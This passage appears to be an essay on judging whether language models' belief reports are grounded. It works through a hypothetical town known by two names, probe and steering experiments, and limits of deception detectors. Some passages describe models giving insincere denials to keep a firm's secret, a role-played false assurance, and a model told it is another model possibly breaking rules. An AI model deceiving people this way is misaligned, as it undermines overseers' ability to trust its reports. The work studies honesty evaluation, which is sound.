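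To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers then estimated which parts of the newly trained weights each model used for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two (where 1 means complete overlap) averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reporters tend to draw on the same information when they choose and when they describe their choices. But the two groups' scores overlap too much to show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a correct confabulator, a model that describes its own state correctly without drawing on that state.

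These were preferences of invented characters, and a belief about a town may work differently. Even so, the experiment gives evaluators a reason not to assume that a model is hiding a belief it doesn't report. If a model's choices show that it takes Velmar to be on the coast, but it reports no such belief, it may be unable to report what it acts on.

### When the question changes the answer

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. They repeated the questions at every turn of 100 conversations and compared the ratings with probes for the same four states.

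The ratings were only weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question. Where the two were significantly correlated, the earlier readings explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Readings from just after the question explained 13.6%. The question shifted the readings a lot, and a question about the length of the model's last answer shifted them just as much.

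The ratings had some basis in the models' internal states. When the researchers pushed a model's activity in the direction that a probe associated with a state such as happiness, the rating of that state changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. A report can therefore depend on the state it describes and at least as much on other states. To count as grounded, it should be sensitive to the state it describes in particular.

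The study covers moods in fairly small models, so its figures may not carry over to beliefs or to larger systems. Its warning about order still applies to the invented town, because a question that mentions both "Velmar" and "Ostrey" might lead a model to connect them for the first time. An evaluator who wants to know what the model believed beforehand should use a separate conversation to ask whether the names refer to the same town.

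### Moore's paradox with two names

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" might be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) presented 12 models with 200 sentences of this kind, each attributed to a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Acceptance also depended on what Robin was doing. If she was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average for models that reasoned before answering.

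Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a rule they had learned about such sentences. The models didn't seem to work this out by thinking about Robin's beliefs. When asked separately when Robin would say such a sentence and what situation she might be in if she had said it, they often gave answers that didn't match, and reasoning increased the mismatch. Much of the written reasoning also mentioned Moore.

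Kripke's puzzle suggests a harder test. "Velmar is on the coast, but I don't believe that Ostrey is on the coast" sounds sensible from someone who thinks they are two towns. But if each name contributes only the town it refers to, the speaker is asserting something and denying that they believe it, as in Moore's example. A rule about the form of sentences would miss this. If a model has the information that both names refer to one town and reasons about Robin, it should rate her statement as odd if she also knew this and understandable if she didn't.

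A model could also use such a rule when it talks about itself. After stating that Velmar is on the coast, it could add that it believes this only because denying the belief would sound wrong. Its statements and its reports of belief would always agree, but we could not tell from this whether any internal state had produced the reports.

### Contradictory reports can be faithful

A model can also report contradictory beliefs accurately. Suppose it reports "I believe that Velmar is on the coast" and "I believe that Ostrey is not on the coast". Each report may describe a state that guides the model's choices, and the model may make the report because of that state. If so, on the Russellian way of counting propositions, the model has accurately reported two contradictory beliefs. Training it to make its reports agree might make them less accurate, because it might then say it believes that Velmar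 and Ostrey are both on the coast while still sending lorries inland to Ostrey.

Conflicting statements are therefore weak evidence of lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that many tests for deception establish what a model believes in one setting and assume that it believes the same in another. They argue that changing the prompt can change the belief. When one thing has two names, such a test can go wrong even if the belief stays the same. An evaluator might use the name "Velmar" to establish that a model knows where a town is, then ask about the same town as "Ostrey". If the model answers differently because it doesn't know that both names refer to the same town, the evaluator would wrongly record a lie.

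Reports that someone *lacks* a belief are harder to assess, because the theories disagree about what would make them true. In the table, a is b, and a speaker accepts "a is F" but not "b is F". The speaker has beliefs, answers sincerely and doesn't know that a is b.

| Position | "I believe that a is F" | "I do not believe that b is F" |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | true | false: the speaker believes it under the guise that goes with "a" |
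| Fregeans | true | true, if the report concerns the sense that the speaker attaches to "b" |
| Fine's relationism | true | false if a report only has to match the belief's content; true if the two must also be coordinated |
| Lewis | true, but the belief's object is not the proposition that "a is F" expresses | false: the speaker's belief also makes "I believe that b is F" true |
| Marcus | true, provided that a could be F | false: the names are interchangeable |
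| Constantinescu, for names in two languages | true | true: we may not translate the speaker's "a" as "b" |
| Contextualists | true where the speaker's idea of a matters | true where only the speaker's idea of b matters; false where both do |
| Williamson | true | sincere but false |

On Williamson's view, the "Just Ask" rule misleads speakers about their own beliefs here, because they accept the same proposition under the other name. If he or Salmon is right, the second report is inaccurate and so not faithful. The mistake would come from not knowing that both names refer to one town, rather than from poor access to one's own mind. A model could therefore make it even while monitoring its internal activity perfectly.

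Evaluators can ask the model which sentences it accepts without waiting for philosophers to settle the matter. The answer "I accept 'Velmar is on the coast' and I don't accept 'Ostrey is on the coast'" can be true on every view in the table. For a case like Peter's, with a single name, evaluators would also have to specify which context the name comes from, for instance the documents about fishing. Such an answer leaves open how to count the model's beliefs about the town.

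### Questioning a model about the town

Suppose the model plans deliveries for a firm. Ships are cheaper where there is a harbour, and only lorries can reach inland towns. An evaluator gives it orders for Velmar and Ostrey in separate conversations. It chooses a ship in 19 out of 20 runs for Velmar and 1 out of 20 for Ostrey. In fresh conversations, it gives a probability of 95% that Velmar is on the coast and 5% that Ostrey is. It also reports believing that Velmar is on the coast and not believing that Ostrey is.

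She then uses a probe that already works well for other towns. While the model is reading the orders, before anyone has asked about its beliefs, the probe classifies "Velmar is on the coast" as true for the model and "Ostrey is on the coast" as false. In another conversation, she asks the model whether Velmar is Ostrey, and it says no. When she tells it that they are one town, it says that its information conflicts, puts both probabilities at 50% and asks for a map before choosing.

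All the evidence so far suggests that the model doesn't know the two names refer to the same place. To test whether its reports are grounded in its internal state, she alters the internal pattern so that the probe classifies Ostrey as coastal. If the model then starts both sending ships to Ostrey and reporting that it believes Ostrey is on the coast, its choices and its reports depend on the same state.

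Other results would point to other explanations:

| | Reports and choices | After the evaluator states the identity | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the identity | reports conflict between names; choices fit the report under each name | the model revises both, or points out the conflict | the probe agrees with each report; altering the state changes choice and report |
| Failed retrieval | answers about Ostrey vary with the wording, as for an unknown town | the model applies what it knows about Velmar | the probe gives no stable verdict on Ostrey |
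| Insincerity | the model denies believing what its choices under the *same* name rely on | the denial can continue | the probe classifies the denied claim as true |
| Ungrounded report | reports may or may not fit the choices | reports may change merely because of what she said | altering the state changes the choice but not the report |

The last two rows can look alike. Suppose the firm has told the model to keep the firm's harbours secret, so the model denies believing that any town is on the coast. Altering its state won't change those denials either. The evaluator should therefore remove the reason for secrecy and repeat the test. An insincere model's reports should now change with its state, while ungrounded reports still won't. She should also consider whether the model is playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a Secret Service agent guarding a facility.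 When the President asked about a possible breach, the model wrote its false assurance like a scene from a novel, including posture and eye contact, so it is hard to call the assurance an attempt to deceive anybody.

An evaluator also can't correct a model permanently, the way someone could correct Pierre. If she tells the model that Velmar is Ostrey, the correction applies only to that conversation, and the model starts the next one with the same confusion. Its answers can also differ between conversations when it has no new information. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. In their examples, about half of the variation in the answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A single conversation is therefore a poor sample of what a model believes.

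### When the model has two ways of thinking of itself

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. When Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley, he stopped following the trail and straightened the sack.

He might have seen himself in a mirror on the way and, without recognising himself, thought "He is making a mess." On the Russellian view, that is the same proposition he later expressed with "I am making a mess", since both are about Perry. But only the second thought made him look in his trolley. Thinking "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he knew that he was John Perry. To explain what he did, we have to mention a *first-person guise*, the way people think of themselves as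 themselves. Chalmers's scenarios include a marked centre to capture this kind of difference.

Language models also refer to themselves in several ways: as "I", by a product name, as a kind of system, or as the author of a text. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied, mistakenly, that it had one. In one such answer it called itself a large language model and attributed temperature settings to "traditional" language models. It seems to have had the general fact but not applied it to itself, rather like the forgetful Pierre. Reminding the model that it was a language model with a temperature helped at the low setting, but at the high setting it again denied having one. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and the denials may just repeat something in its training.

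Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It then answered as Qwen, and usually only strong evidence or unusually manipulative prompts could change that. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They take this as a sign that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself. A model that was only playing a role as instructed might behave in much the same way, but the contrast with pretending gives their reading some support.

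If they are right, a model in this state could accept "Google made Gemini" and sincerely say "Google did not make me". A lie detector that relied on the model's usual answers might wrongly call this a lie. The name may affect the model's actions as well as its reports. Perry did nothing about the sugar while he thought the culprit was somebody else. A model that accepts "Gemini must not give out this information" might give it out while it takes itself to be Qwen, so its agreement with a rule about Gemini would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

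A model can also make the opposite mistake and take someone else's words for its own. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as though Claude had produced it, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the point where the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on something internal. This is good evidence that the model was consulting its earlier state. But its answer was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A report can therefore depend on an internal state and still be inaccurate.

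Suppose, finally, that a model reviews a report written by a copy of itself in another conversation, and writes that the author was careless. Nothing earlier in its own conversation shows who wrote the report, so it could recognise the author only from the style or from being told. The case resembles Perry chasing the messy shopper, except that Perry's case had only one candidate for "I". Smolin and Wilder mention several for a model, including the underlying program, the single running conversation and the character it has adopted. "I wrote this report" is true if "I" stands for the underlying program and false if it stands for this conversation. An evaluator can't count "I didn't write it" as a mistake until she says which candidate she means by "you".
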